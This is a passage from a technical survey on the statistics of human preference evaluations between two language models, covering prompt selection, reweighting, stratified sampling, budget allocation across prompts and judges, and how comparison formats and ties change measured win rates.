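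Selecting prompts by metric consistency is especially dangerous with only two models. Suppose A and B are equally good overall, but judges prefer B 70% of the time on half the prompts and A 70% of the time on the other half. A good metric will detect this pattern, and its total will put one model slightly ahead by chance. If that model is B, the prompts "consistent" with the overall result are those that favor B. A team that kept only those prompts would measure a 70% win rate and need just 66 judgments to confirm a difference that doesn't exist in its traffic. Zouhar and colleagues designed the rule for ranking many models, where no single pair determines which prompts are consistent.

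Selecting prompts can also disadvantage one of the tested models. Zouhar and colleagues warn against choosing prompts with low average scores when the scores come from a model under test, because those prompts are especially hard for that model. They call this "unfair evaluation bias."

The team could easily make this mistake by building its test from A's recorded failures. Suppose A and B are identical, each writes a bad response to any prompt 20% of the time, and a good response always beats a bad one. The team collects prompts to which A responded badly and compares those recorded responses with new ones from B. B writes a good response and wins 80% of the time, and it ties the other 20%. Counting each tie as half a win, B's win rate is 90%. Having A write new responses would remove the bias in this example, but not if some prompts were consistently harder for A than for B.

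### What reweighting costs

Averaging the votes on selected prompts estimates the win rate on those prompts, not on the team's traffic. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) makes the same point about benchmarks with answer keys, where a plain average over selected questions is a biased estimate of the overall score. The standard correction is to select prompts at random with known probabilities and reweight the votes. If a prompt makes up a share p of the traffic and the evaluator draws it with probability q, each vote on it gets a weight of p/q.

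In the earlier example, B wins 75% of the votes on debugging, which is a fifth of the traffic, and half the votes elsewhere, for an overall margin of 0.05. If the team devotes 80% of its judgments to debugging, the unweighted margin rises to 0.20, and 66 judgments are enough to detect it. To recover the overall margin, the team weights each debugging vote by 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and every other vote by 0.8/0.2 = 4. The few votes on other prompts then dominate the result and make it noisy.

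| Share of judgments on debugging | Unweighted margin | Value of 1,000 judgments after reweighting | Judgments needed to detect the overall margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (random selection) | 0.050 | 1,000 | 1,051 |
| 50% | 0.125 | 735 | 1,430 |
| 80% | 0.200 | 308 | 3,420 |
| 95% | 0.238 | 78 | 13,500 |

The third column gives the number of randomly selected judgments needed for about the same precision. If the team judged only debugging prompts, it could not recover the overall margin by weighting, because it would have no votes on the rest of its traffic.

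The loss is not a result of choosing the wrong prompts. With one vote per prompt, this kind of reweighting can never make the estimated margin more precise than random selection would. To see why, write each vote as +½ for B or −½ for A, so that the average is the margin. For n votes with weights p/q, the variance of the estimated margin is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{1}{4}\sum_x \frac{p(x)^2}{q(x)} - \delta^2\right).$$

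The ¼ is the square of a vote, which is the same on every prompt. By this measure, no prompt gives less noisy votes than another, so changing the mix of prompts only adds variation from the weights. The sum equals 1 when q = p and is larger for any other q.

Very small selection probabilities are the most harmful. If the team draws a prompt with a thousandth of its usual probability, a vote on it gets a weight of 1,000. In a sample of 1,000 judgments, that one vote would be enough to move the estimated win rate from 50% to 100%. *Generative Active Testing* (2026) describes a "variance explosion" of this kind in a test that selected groups of questions and then questions within them. The weighted, unbiased estimate had a larger error than the biased plain average.

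### Stratified sampling and forecasts

To do better than random selection, the team needs to use some knowledge of how the votes will go. One way is stratified sampling, in which the team divides its traffic into groups, draws prompts at random within each group, and combines the groups' win rates according to their known shares of traffic. If the number of judgments in each group is proportional to its share, the results need no further weighting, and a group such as debugging prompts can't be overrepresented or underrepresented by chance.

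This removes the variance between groups, so the fraction saved is about 4 times that variance when the overall margin is small. In the debugging example, the variance between the two groups is 0.01, so the saving is only about 4%. If the variance between prompts were 0.05, as in an earlier example, sorting prompts perfectly by win rate would save about 20%.

The team might expect to save more by taking extra judgments from the group where the versions differ. But the best allocation for estimating the overall margin, called Neyman allocation, gives each group a number of judgments proportional to

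$$w_k\sqrt{p_k(1-p_k)},$$

where w_k is the group's share of the traffic and p_k is its win rate. The square root is largest at a win rate of 50%, so groups on which the versions are level get slightly more than their share. Debugging would get 17.8% of the judgments, less than its 20% of the traffic. A team that wants an overall win rate should therefore avoid concentrating on the prompts that separate the versions best.

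Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* that this approach works well on benchmarks with answer keys. They had a smaller model answer each question ten times and grouped the questions by how much the answers disagreed. They gave more of the budget to questions with more disagreement, but at most about 1.7 times as much per question as to those with the least. With 70 graded answers, this reduced the squared error by up to 28% compared with random selection. Methods that weighted individual questions did not beat random selection on any of the four benchmarks.

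Sampling some groups of prompts less than others saves fewer samples with preference votes than with an answer key. When a benchmark has an answer key, a strong model may get most easy questions right every time, so those questions need few samples. Preferences are seldom so one-sided. The standard deviation of a vote is 0.50 at a win rate of 50% and still 0.43 at 75%, so every group needs nearly its full share of samples.

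A category's weight in the final result must match its share of user traffic. Raju and colleagues used stratified sampling to select 1,573 prompts in 14 categories, with roughly 100 or more in each, so that no category would dominate. This makes it easier to compare models within a category such as law or Thai. But a plain average over the whole set gives Thai about as much weight as law, regardless of how often users send each kind of prompt. The set separated 38 of 45 model pairs, compared with 36 for Arena-Hard, but it has three times as many prompts, so the small gain can't be attributed to the categories.

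Forecasts for individual prompts can help in a similar way. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues use theirs to choose prompts, and they build the p/q weights into a test of which model is better. With poor forecasts, the test needs more judgments, but its error rate stays within the chosen limit. For small margins, their formula implies that perfect forecasts would increase the evidence per judgment by a fraction equal to about four times the between-prompt variance. A variance of 0.05 would give a 20% increase, so the modest advantage in their experiments is unsurprising. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026) instead keeps the weighting and adds cheap automated predictions to the estimate, so that the weights apply mainly to the prediction errors. When the predictions are accurate, these errors are small and the weights add less noise.

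Lee concludes that if all types of prompts are about equally informative, no allocation of judgments does substantially better in the worst case than sampling each type in proportion to its frequency. Concentrating judgments on a few types can help when those types account for most of the difference between the models, and an evaluator may be able to identify them by screening during data collection.

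### Selecting with models that are not in the test

Reweighting corrects the mix of prompts, but it does not remove the advantage B gets when the team compares it with A's recorded failures. The team can avoid that problem by using other models to select the prompts. Zouhar and colleagues tried this on the translation data, using four randomly chosen models to select the texts and the remaining models to test the selection. The metric variance, consistency and diversity rules were 92.3% to 92.6% accurate, compared with 91.8% for random selection. All three results were within random selection's 0.9-point margin of error, so most of the benefit may depend on having responses from the models under test.

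Studies of benchmark compression, which try to reproduce a full benchmark's scores with fewer questions, also find random selection hard to beat. *Putting HUMANS first* (2026) studied models that process audio, using 12 to select items and 6 others to test them. Scores on 200 random items correlated at 0.959 with scores on the full benchmark, and random selection did better overall than choosing items by variance. A method that looks for representative items did best for sets of up to 30. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026) tested four methods that use only the benchmark's own data, without model responses. On six benchmarks cut to a fifth of their size, these methods often had much larger errors than random selection.

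Using models outside the test to select prompts can still introduce bias if they are closely related to A or B. If the team used an older version of A, the list might emphasize weaknesses that A inherited and B's developers had fixed. Unrelated models avoid this, but the prompts on which they differ may have little to do with the change from A to B. The test would then be fair but no better than a random sample of prompts at detecting the team's improvement.

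## Dividing a fixed budget among prompts, judges and model pairs

Suppose the team has chosen its prompts and can pay for 1,000 decisive judgments. It still has to decide how many judges see each prompt, how many prompts each judge sees and, if it has trained several candidate versions, which to compare.

Say B's true win rate is 55% and the between-prompt variance is 0.04, so that B's win rate on a typical prompt is about 20 points away from its average. The earlier variance formula then gives these results for 1,000 judgments:

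| Prompts | Votes per prompt | Standard error | Detection power | Worth in single votes on new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.016 | 89% | 1,000 |
| 500 | 2 | 0.017 | 84% | 860 |
| 200 | 5 | 0.020 | 70% | 610 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.025 | 53% | 410 |
| 50 | 20 | 0.032 | 35% | 250 |

The team loses nearly 40% of the value of its budget if it collects five votes on each of 200 prompts, but only about 14% if it collects two votes per prompt.

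A similar pattern appears in tests with answer keys. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) divided a fixed number of model calls among questions, rewordings of the instructions and repeated runs on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Differences between questions caused about 80% of the variance, so the best plan was to use every available question before adding rewordings. Reallocating the calls this way roughly halved the error.

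### When repeated votes pay

The table assumes that a new prompt is free. If it costs c times as much as a judgment, the number of votes per prompt that gives the smallest standard error for the money is about

$$K \approx \sqrt{c\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[p_x(1-p_x)]}{\mathrm{Var}(p_x)}}.$$

In this example, the fraction is 0.2075/0.04, or about 5.2, so a second vote is worth buying when a new prompt costs more than 39% of a judgment. If a lawyer charges $20 to write each prompt and a judgment costs $3.25, the rate that Shaib and colleagues paid per article, the best plan is to buy five or six votes per prompt. For $3,250, the team could buy one vote on each of 139 prompts, with a standard error of 4.2 points, or six votes on each of 82 prompts, with a standard error of 3.0 points. The same reasoning applies when the responses are expensive, for example when each model works on a programming task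 for hours.

Even when judges are unreliable, collecting single votes on more prompts can detect an improvement with fewer judgments than collecting repeated votes on fewer prompts. Suppose B's response is better on 60% of prompts, and each judge picks the better response 70% of the time. Single votes give B a win rate of 54%. If five judges vote on each prompt and the team counts only the majority, B wins 56.7% of prompts, because a majority of five is right 84% of the time. Detecting that larger margin takes about 580 prompts, or 2,900 judgments, while single votes would require 1,642 judgments.

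Repeats are more useful for finding bad judges. If a fifth of the judges click at random, they shrink a margin of 0.05 to 0.04. By giving all the judges a few prompts in common, the team can see whose votes bear no relation to anyone else's. Removing those judges would cut the number of judgments it has to collect from 1,642 to about 1,310, minus whatever the check costs. (Panels of automated judges, whose extra votes are cheap, are a separate case.)

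If the team also wants to know how much people disagree, it needs at least two votes per prompt. In the example, two judges would agree on 58.5% of prompts, compared with 50.5% if B's win rate were 55% on every prompt. Two votes on each of 500 prompts would usually be enough to detect that difference.

### Google's simulations of items and raters

In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) studied how to split a budget between items and raters when people supply the reference labels for a test. They built a simulator and fitted it to five sets of human labels. In each run, model A labels items just as the human raters do, while model B's labels contain random noise, so a good evaluation should find that A is better. The simulated budgets ranged from 100 to 50,000 ratings, with 1 to 500 ratings per item.

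The most relevant of their measures here are accuracy and total variation. Accuracy measures whether a model's most common label for an item matches the raters'. Total variation compares the full distribution of labels, so it distinguishes a comment that 60% of raters call toxic from one that 95% call toxic. The table shows the smallest budget that gave a significant result at one level of noise, and the number of ratings per item that worked best with that budget.

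| Labels | Accuracy: total ratings | Accuracy: ratings per item | Total variation: total ratings | Total variation: ratings per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| Chatbot safety | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| Offensive posts | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Job tweets, 5 labels | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| Job tweets, 12 labels | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

In *Building better AI benchmarks*, a summary for Google Research's blog, Korn and Welty (2026) conclude that evaluations that try to capture the range of opinion often need more than ten raters per item for reliable results, and that the usual one to five are often too few. For evaluations of agreement with the majority, they recommend more items instead. A win rate is an average over single votes and does not depend on the spread of votes on any one prompt, so a team measuring it should also add prompts before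 adding raters.

Even for the range of opinion, the numbers of raters in the table are probably too high. At 240 ratings per item, a budget of 250 covers only one tweet. That can be enough in the simulation because B's labels contain the same proportion of noise on every item. Real models differ on some prompts and not on others, so the result of a test on one prompt would depend mostly on which prompt was chosen. Pandita and colleagues acknowledge that they did not try other kinds of noise or collect new data to check their results.

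Their results for toxic comments also show that extra raters can add little. With 2,500 ratings and less noise, the better model had the higher accuracy in 86% of runs at one rating per comment, 65% at ten and 23% at 250. At 250 ratings per comment, the budget covers only ten comments, so many runs probably ended in ties. When the models were compared by total variation, the better model scored better in 86% of runs at one rating per comment, 77% at ten and 87% at 250.

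### Judges who vote on many prompts

So far, every vote on a new prompt has counted as independent. But if the same person votes on 100 prompts, that person's tastes affect all 100 votes. Suppose J judges share n prompts equally, with one vote per prompt, and the judges' personal win rates for B have a variance of σ². The variance of the measured win rate is then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J}-\frac{1}{n}\right).$$

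If personal win rates typically differ from the average by 5 points, a win rate estimated from 1,000 votes by ten judges has a standard error of 2.2 points. The same number of votes from 100 judges gives a standard error of 1.6 points, almost as low as with 1,000 judges. With only ten judges, adding prompts could not bring the standard error below 1.6 points.

Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on real ratings in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*. They repeatedly drew random samples from existing datasets, either picking raters separately for each item, as if nobody rated more than one item, or keeping the same raters across items, as most real projects do.

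Keeping the raters together consistently made the evidence look weaker. In a dataset where all 123 raters had judged all 350 chatbot conversations, the p-value for a difference in accuracy at 5,000 ratings rose from 0.019 to 0.045. In the toxicity data, where the same people had rated batches of 20 comments, the number of ratings needed to detect a difference rose from 500 to 2,500 for accuracy and from 500 to 1,000 for a measure that compares the spread of labels.

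Pandita and colleagues recommend that designers consider having more people rate each item. Their chatbot experiment does not separate the effect of more ratings per item from the effect of more raters overall. Every sampled rater rated every sampled item, so going from 40 to 100 ratings per conversation also meant going from 40 to 100 raters. A preference evaluation can add judges without repeating any prompts by giving each judge a different set. In the toxicity data, where the number of ratings per comment and the total number of raters could vary separately, one rating per comment still worked best for accuracy.

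### Stable ranking probability

In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) studied how to assign translations to raters so that repeating the study would give the same ranking of systems. Professional translators marked errors in the output of 15 English–German and 13 English–Chinese systems, and software converted the marks into scores. Three translators rated each of 181 documents, so Riley and colleagues could simulate many smaller studies by sampling different subsets of the ratings.

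Stable ranking probability is the share of stable pairs among pairs of studies that use the same design. A pair is stable if every significant difference in the first study has the same direction in the second, whether or not it is significant there. If even one of those differences reverses, the whole pair counts as unstable.

For a fixed number of ratings, collecting one rating per translation consistently gave more stable results than collecting two ratings on half as many documents. How translations were assigned to raters mattered even more. For English–German, stability roughly doubled when the same person rated all the systems' translations of a document, compared with assigning translations to raters at random. A strict rater then lowers every system's score, so the differences between systems remain. Pairwise judging also controls for strictness because each judge sees both responses,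 although a judge who likes long answers will still favor the model that writes them.

Riley and colleagues found that equal rater workloads gave more stable rankings for English–German, while very unequal workloads gave more stable rankings for English–Chinese. They attribute the English–Chinese result to unusually noisy ratings of individual documents and still recommend equal workloads. All their raters were trained professionals, so collecting one rating per item could be riskier with casual judges.

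Stable ranking probability can be high even when most studies miss a small improvement, because a study that finds no significant differences has no ranking for a repeat to contradict and so counts as stable. If judges liked A and B equally, 5% of studies would report a false difference and a repeat would contradict half of those reports, giving a stable ranking probability of 97.5%. If B's true win rate were 54% and each study had 300 judgments, the probability would be about 98%, even though 72% of the studies would miss the improvement. This was less of a problem for Riley and colleagues, because many of their systems were so far apart that nearly every simulated study detected the difference. For two similar models, stable ranking probability is hard to interpret without the detection power.

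### Lee's theory of allocation

Lee asks a different question about a fixed budget, which is whether the team could detect more by shifting judgments from one type of prompt to another. The theory again uses Kullback–Leibler divergence as its measure of evidence. For one judgment with a margin of δ, the exact formula is

$$\left(\tfrac12+\delta\right)\ln(1+2\delta)+\left(\tfrac12-\delta\right)\ln(1-2\delta) \approx 2\delta^2.$$

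Evidence from independent judgments adds up. If the team collects N_i judgments on prompts of type i, where the margin is δ_i, the accumulated information is about

$$I \approx 2\sum_i N_i\,\delta_i^2.$$

Now let w_i be each type's share of the traffic, and suppose the team knows the average squared margin, μ = Σ w_i δ_i², but not which types produce it. Lee looks for the worst case. For any division of the judgments, some type has the smallest number relative to its share, N_i/w_i. If the models differ only on that type, the accumulated information is just

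$$I \approx 2\mu\,\min_i \frac{N_i}{w_i}.$$

The smallest ratio cannot exceed the total budget, and it equals the budget only when every type gets judgments in proportion to its share. Proportional allocation therefore protects best against the worst case.

Suppose coding makes up 20% of the traffic, the budget is 1,000 judgments and μ is 0.0025. The table compares the information from a proportional split with that from an even split.

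| Where the models differ | Margin there | 200 coding, 800 other | 500 coding, 500 other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only on coding | 0.112 | 5.0 | 12.5 |
| Only on other prompts | 0.056 | 5.0 | 3.1 |
| Equally on both | 0.050 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

An even split gives the team two and a half times as much information if the difference lies in coding, and more than a third less if it doesn't.

Lee applies this result to cases where all types of prompts are about equally informative, but the proof depends on the opposite case, in which the whole difference is in one type. When the difference is spread evenly, as in the last row, every allocation gives the same information, so proportional allocation has no advantage. Lee's practical point still holds there, since moving judgments between types cannot help, but it follows from simple addition and doesn't need the theorem.

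The worst case is also impossible for rare types. With μ at 0.0025, a type that makes up 1% of the traffic would need a margin of 0.5, which means unanimous judges, but Lee's model allows margins of at most 0.25. The theorem also does not determine constant factors. It shows how the error rate falls as the budget grows, but another allocation could still reach the same error rate with half as many judgments.

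### Information that no test can use

Lee also proves a matching converse, that enough accumulated information makes reliable detection possible. The test in the proof weights each vote by how likely it was under the true margin on that prompt. This test isn't practical, because evaluators don't know those margins before running the evaluation.

The gap is serious when margins cancel. Suppose B has a margin of +0.20 on half the prompts and −0.20 on the other half, and the two halves can't be told apart from the prompts themselves. Each judgment carries about 0.08 units of information, so 1,000 judgments carry 80, far more than the 5 in the last example. But if each randomly drawn prompt gets only one vote, the votes are independent and equally likely to go to A or B, just like coin flips, so no analysis of them can detect a difference between the models.

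Repeated votes recover some of this information. Two judges would agree on 58% of these prompts, compared with 50% if every margin were zero. Detecting this difference takes about 410 prompts with two votes each. Smaller margins require far more prompts, because a margin of δ raises agreement above 50% by only 2δ². With margins of +0.05 and −0.05, the team would need about 105,000 prompts with two votes each.

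Even then, as in the earlier cancellation example, the result would have shown only that the models differ on some prompts. Lee's theory concerns a test of whether the margin is zero on every prompt, not whether users prefer B on average.

### Two-stage screening

If a few types of prompts produce most of the difference, Lee proposes finding them first. The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect the same small number of judgments, b, on each of the m types of prompts.
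2. Estimate the margin on each type and keep the types with the largest squared estimates. Lee suggests keeping 10% to 30% of them.
3. Spend the rest of the budget on those types, in proportion to their shares of the traffic.
4. Test for a difference using only the judgments from step 3.

It is important to leave the screening votes out of the test. Screening selected the types partly because one model got more votes on them by chance, so counting those votes again would produce false alarms.

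Screening uses much of the budget. Lee recommends a b of at least 10 log m, which with 20 types is 30 judgments per type, or 600 of the team's 1,000. If B has a margin of 0.05 on every type, the remaining 400 judgments detect it only 52% of the time, compared with 89% for an ordinary random sample of 1,000. If B has a margin of 0.25 on four of the 20 types and none elsewhere, screening will usually find most of the four, and 400 judgments are then more than enough to detect the improvement. Lee's simulations show the same contrast. When the signal was concentrated, the procedure helped even though it seldom picked exactly the right types.

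A significant result applies only to the types that passed the screening. The test can also miss large differences because step 2 ignores the direction of each margin. The remaining types might include two on which B is much better and two on which it is much worse. If step 4 simply counts wins, these differences cancel out.

Lee advises screening only when the signal is concentrated enough. Under this rule, a team that plans to keep the top fifth of types should screen only if those types account for at least 30% of the total squared margin, one and a half times their share of the types. But the rule uses estimated margins, and noise makes these look concentrated. With two identical models and equal numbers of votes on 20 types, the top four would account for roughly 60% of the total by chance, so a team following the rule would nearly always screen.

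Lee tested the procedure on existing votes by drawing them in the order it would have collected them. Arena prompts almost never repeat for a given pair of models, so Lee grouped them into broad types, such as languages. Screening did not raise average detection power, and lowered it for some pairs. This shows that language was a poor guide to where the models differed. Grouping by task might have worked better, so the differences may still have been concentrated in certain kinds of prompts.

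On MT-Bench, Lee treated each question as its own type. Average power over 15 pairs of models rose from 0.067 to 0.081, with a gain of 0.175 for one pair and none for most. Both averages are barely above 0.05, the rate at which the tests would report a difference between identical models. They are also hard to reconcile with the large margins Lee found on MT-Bench. At the median margin of 0.285, just ten judgments would give a power of about 0.33, so the tests in the replay must have used very few votes. Lee's guideline would require about 3,500 screening judgments for 80 questions, but MT-Bench has only around 224 votes per pair. The replay is therefore little evidence of how the procedure would perform with an adequate budget.

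### Choosing which models to compare

Suppose a team has trained five candidates and has 2,000 judgments to find the best. It could compare each candidate with a fixed baseline, as AlpacaEval does, using 400 judgments per candidate. The difference between two candidates' win rates would then have a standard error of 3.5 percentage points. Or it could spread the judgments over the ten possible pairs of candidates, 200 each, and combine them in a Bradley–Terry model. For closely matched candidates, the standard error falls to about 2.2 points, because each judgment provides information about two candidates instead of one. Comparing against the baseline would take 2.5 times as many judgments to reach the same precision.

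Combining votes in this way assumes that preferences are consistent across opponents. In *UNICBE*, Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025) found 81 cycles among 1.7 million Arena votes on 129 models. In each cycle, one model beat a second, the second beat a third and the third beat the first. They included pairs with as few as 50 votes, where chance moves a win rate by about 7 points, so some of the cycles are probably noise.

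Yuan and colleagues' method chooses each comparison based on the judgments already collected. It favors models and prompts with few judgments, and pairs whose win rates are still uncertain. On AlpacaEval, with an automated judge, it matched the accuracy of random selection with over 17% fewer judgments. When new models were added over time, it needed over 50% fewer, since the older models already had many judgments. A team that adds a sixth candidate later should likewise give most of its new judgments to comparisons that include it.

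Yuan and colleagues want accurate scores for all the models and argue that even coverage gives the least bias. A team that only wants the best candidate can stop spending on the weak ones. In *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking*, Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026) tested a simple way to do this. Annotators first score five outputs from every model. The method then picks each next model to evaluate at random, with a probability inversely proportional to its current rank, so the leader is twice as likely to be picked as the runner-up and ten times as likely as the model in tenth place.

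With 15 models, the leader would receive about 30% of the evaluations, compared with 6.7% under an equal split. If the models are ranked correctly and their scores are equally noisy, comparing the top two to a given precision takes a third as many total evaluations as under an equal split, while comparing the bottom two takes about three times as many.

Zouhar and colleagues replayed 37 translation competitions with 290,000 human evaluations. They measured agreement with the full results using a rank correlation that gives most weight to the top models. The correlation averaged 0.951 with their method, 0.924 with equal allocation, and 0.951 with a strategy that could look up the true ranking before each choice. Their method also favors top models, so its gain over equal allocation would be smaller or negative for someone who cared about the whole ranking.

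The method is sensitive to the order of the prompts. If annotators start with the easy ones, the leading models get further down the list and face harder prompts than the rest, which lowers their averages. In the replay, this cut the correlation to 0.849, below the 0.873 for equal allocation in the same order. Adjusting the scores for each prompt's difficulty raised it to 0.903. Zouhar and colleagues also warn that annotators may become stricter as they see more good translations. Their annotators scored one output at a time, so results might differ with pairwise votes. According to the paper, the organizers of the 2026 WMT translation competition have already adopted this kind of sampling.

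Sometimes there is no single best model. In *Beyond Scalar Leaderboards*, Shan, Ai and Ren (2026) look for the Pareto frontier, the set of models that no other model beats on every skill. If one model is best at code and another at creative writing, both are on the frontier. Their algorithm compares each unclassified model with random opponents on each skill. Once the votes make clear whether a model is on the frontier, the algorithm classifies it and stops collecting comparisons for it.

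In replays on three sets of Arena votes, covering text, search and images, the same procedure without early removal needed 4 to 17 times as many comparisons to reach 95% confidence in the result. That baseline shows most directly what removing models saves, but it isn't the strongest competitor. Uniform sampling with a Bradley–Terry model needed only 1.2 times as many comparisons on one dataset, though it needed 18 times as many on another. Uniform sampling with plain win rates needed 15 to 301 times as many. In simulations where all the inferior models were equally hard to rule out, early removal saved almost nothing. The large savings depend on having some models that are easy to rule out, which a set of five similar candidates may not include.

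Picking a winner from several candidates also inflates its measured lead. Suppose the team tests six candidates against A, with 300 judgments each, and all six are exactly as good as A. The highest-scoring one will show a win rate of about 53.7% on average. The team needs to compare the winner with A again, using new judgments, before reporting an improvement.

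## What human judges are asked to compare

Until now, a vote has mostly meant a choice between two responses to one prompt. Evaluators can also ask people to compare whole conversations or to score one model at a time. They can allow or forbid ties, and ask which response is better overall or in some particular way. Each of these choices can change the margin between the same two models.

### Five ways to judge the same chatbots

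Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, tested five human evaluation methods on four chatbots. The reference model was a version of Facebook's BlenderBot with 2.7 billion parameters. The other three each differed from it in one main respect: one had no minimum response length, one had only 90 million parameters, and one was trained on Reddit discussions without fine-tuning on dialogue.

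In the turn-by-turn pairwise method, a paid worker chats with a bot and sees two possible replies after each message, one from each model. The worker picks the better reply, and the conversation continues from it. In the whole-conversation methods, workers read two finished conversations and choose the speaker they would rather talk to. The conversations are either between a bot and a person or "self-chats", in which a bot talks to itself. In the single-model methods, a worker chats with one bot, marks each reply as good or not, and rates the bot from 1 to 5 at the end.

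The table gives the reference model's win rate when Smith and colleagues asked which model workers preferred.

| Method | Against no minimum length | Against the smaller model | Against no fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise, turn by turn | 74% | 49% | 93% |
| Pairwise, whole conversations with people | 77% | 56% | 70% |
| Pairwise, self-chats | 82% | 55% | 66% |
| Single-model, turn by turn | 55% | 59% | 64% |
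| Single-model, final rating | 58% | 60% | 71% |

In the single-model methods, workers did not compare two models, so Smith and colleagues repeatedly drew scores for both models and counted how often the reference model's score was higher.

They suggest a different reason for each column. The model without fine-tuning often gave replies that made little sense in context. A worker mid-chat notices this at once, especially with a sensible reply next to it, but someone reading a finished conversation may not. Differences in length are easiest to see when two conversations are side by side. Differences in model size are subtler and may only show over a whole conversation.

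These explanations are plausible, but three pairs of models are too few to test them. The difference between 49% and 60% in the results for size could be chance, because each turn-by-turn win rate comes from about 40 conversations and has a standard error of about 8 points near 50%. The difference between 93% and 70% is much too large to be chance.

The methods also measure different things. In the turn-by-turn method, when one model gives a bad reply, the conversation continues from the other model's better one, so mistakes don't build up as they would in real use. If the team's users have long conversations, comparing whole conversations is closer to what the team wants to measure, even if the margin is smaller. The percentages would not apply to current chatbots, which rarely produce the nonsense that made the fine-tuning comparison so easy.

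### Why a larger margin can take more work

Workers preferred the reference model's reply on 82% of individual turns, excluding the first turn, which was mostly greetings. Smith and colleagues then counted each conversation as a win for the model that had won more of its turns, which raised the reference model's win rate to 93% of conversations.

According to the sample-size formula, detecting a win rate of 82% takes about 26 individual votes, and detecting one of 93% takes about 14 conversations. Each conversation contains five votes, so the larger margin requires about 70 votes, more than twice as many. Votes within a conversation are correlated, which narrows the gap, but counting them individually still requires fewer votes unless the correlation is above about 0.4.

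Hours of work are a fairer basis for comparing methods than win rates. When Smith and colleagues estimated how many hours each method needed to reach a significant result, they counted each turn's rating separately, because counting only the winner of each conversation gave too few ratings and so required more conversations. The estimates roughly followed the same pattern as the win rates, with different methods doing best for different pairs of models. They probably understate the hours the turn-by-turn method needs, since the significance test treated all votes in a conversation as independent.

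Smith and colleagues also divided the ratings into blocks of 45 minutes of work and measured how much the win rate varied between blocks. Dividing the margin by this variation gives a rough measure of how clearly one block shows the difference. The margins here are averaged over three questions, about preference, humanness and interestingness.

| Method | Against no minimum length | Against the smaller model | Against no fine-tuning |
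|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise, turn by turn, every vote counted | 1.8 | 0.4 | 2.8 |
| Pairwise, turn by turn, winner of each conversation | 1.6 | 0.1 | 3.1 |
| Pairwise, self-chats | 3.3 | 0.6 | 2.3 |
| Single-model, turn by turn, conversation totals | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Single-model, final rating | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.3 |

By this measure, self-chats are nearly as good as turn-by-turn votes at showing the effect of fine-tuning, although their win rate was 27 points lower. Taking the winner of each conversation helps slightly in one column and hurts in the other two. No method clearly shows the difference in size within 45 minutes.

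Mixing turn-by-turn votes with self-chat votes in a ratio of 1 to 5 gave win rates of 80%, 54% and 69% for the three pairs. That is a reasonable compromise for an evaluator who doesn't know what kind of difference to expect, but for each pair at least one method alone gave a higher win rate.

### Side by side or one at a time

Another weakness of scoring models one at a time is that judges' standards change. Smith and colleagues found that single-model scores depended heavily on the day they collected them, so they had to evaluate all four models at the same time.

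Judges' standards also drift over longer periods. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* analyzed 1.26 million Arena votes on pairs of models that never changed. The share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, but in 2024 the stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend. If the team had users score version A in spring and version B in autumn, stricter judging could hide a real improvement. Asking users to compare the two versions directly would largely avoid this problem.

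Side-by-side judging also tends to make judges more consistent, though sometimes only slightly. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) had the same professional translators judge the same translations in three ways: marking errors in one translation at a time, marking errors in two side by side, and choosing the better of two. The agreement scores below use a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

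| Method | Chinese to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|
| Marking errors, one translation | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Marking errors, side by side | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| Choosing the better translation | 0.24 | 0.24 |

The simple choice barely improved agreement and misses some subtle differences, but Song and colleagues estimate that it costs about a third less than marking errors one translation at a time. In a small study of image captions, *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (Minni, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), eight raters were faster and agreed more when they compared captions than when they scored them.

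Evaluators can also combine the two approaches. In *SAM Audio* (2025), raters scored two outputs side by side and also said which they preferred. Judging outputs side by side rather than separately narrowed the confidence interval for the difference by up to about 20%, which the paper equates to a cost saving of about 30%. But each item took two minutes, versus one for a plain comparison, so the saving doesn't apply to a team that already uses plain comparisons.

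The preference question also widened the gap between the two scores by about 0.15 points per item. Part of the increase may come from raters adjusting their scores to match their stated preference, so the wider gap alone doesn't show that the scores became more informative.

### What to do with ties

Some evaluators force judges to choose and others let them declare a tie. *Trends and Directions of Preference Elicitation and Assessment in Food Science* describes the paired comparison test as a forced choice. *Static Vs. Agentic Game Master AI for Facilitating Solo Role-Playing Experiences* (2025) notes that a tie option may hide slight preferences, while a forced choice may produce random answers from people who have no preference.

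If there is a tie option, the evaluator must also decide how to count the ties. Lee found a median tie rate of 11.4% among Arena pairs with at least 200 decisive judgments, and 21.1% among near-ties. Lee then compared dropping ties with giving each model half a vote. Half votes reduced the 10th-percentile margin from 0.133 to 0.105 and raised the number of judgments required from 186 to 300. (These counts are about a quarter higher than Lee's own formula gives for those margins, but their ratio is what the formula implies.)

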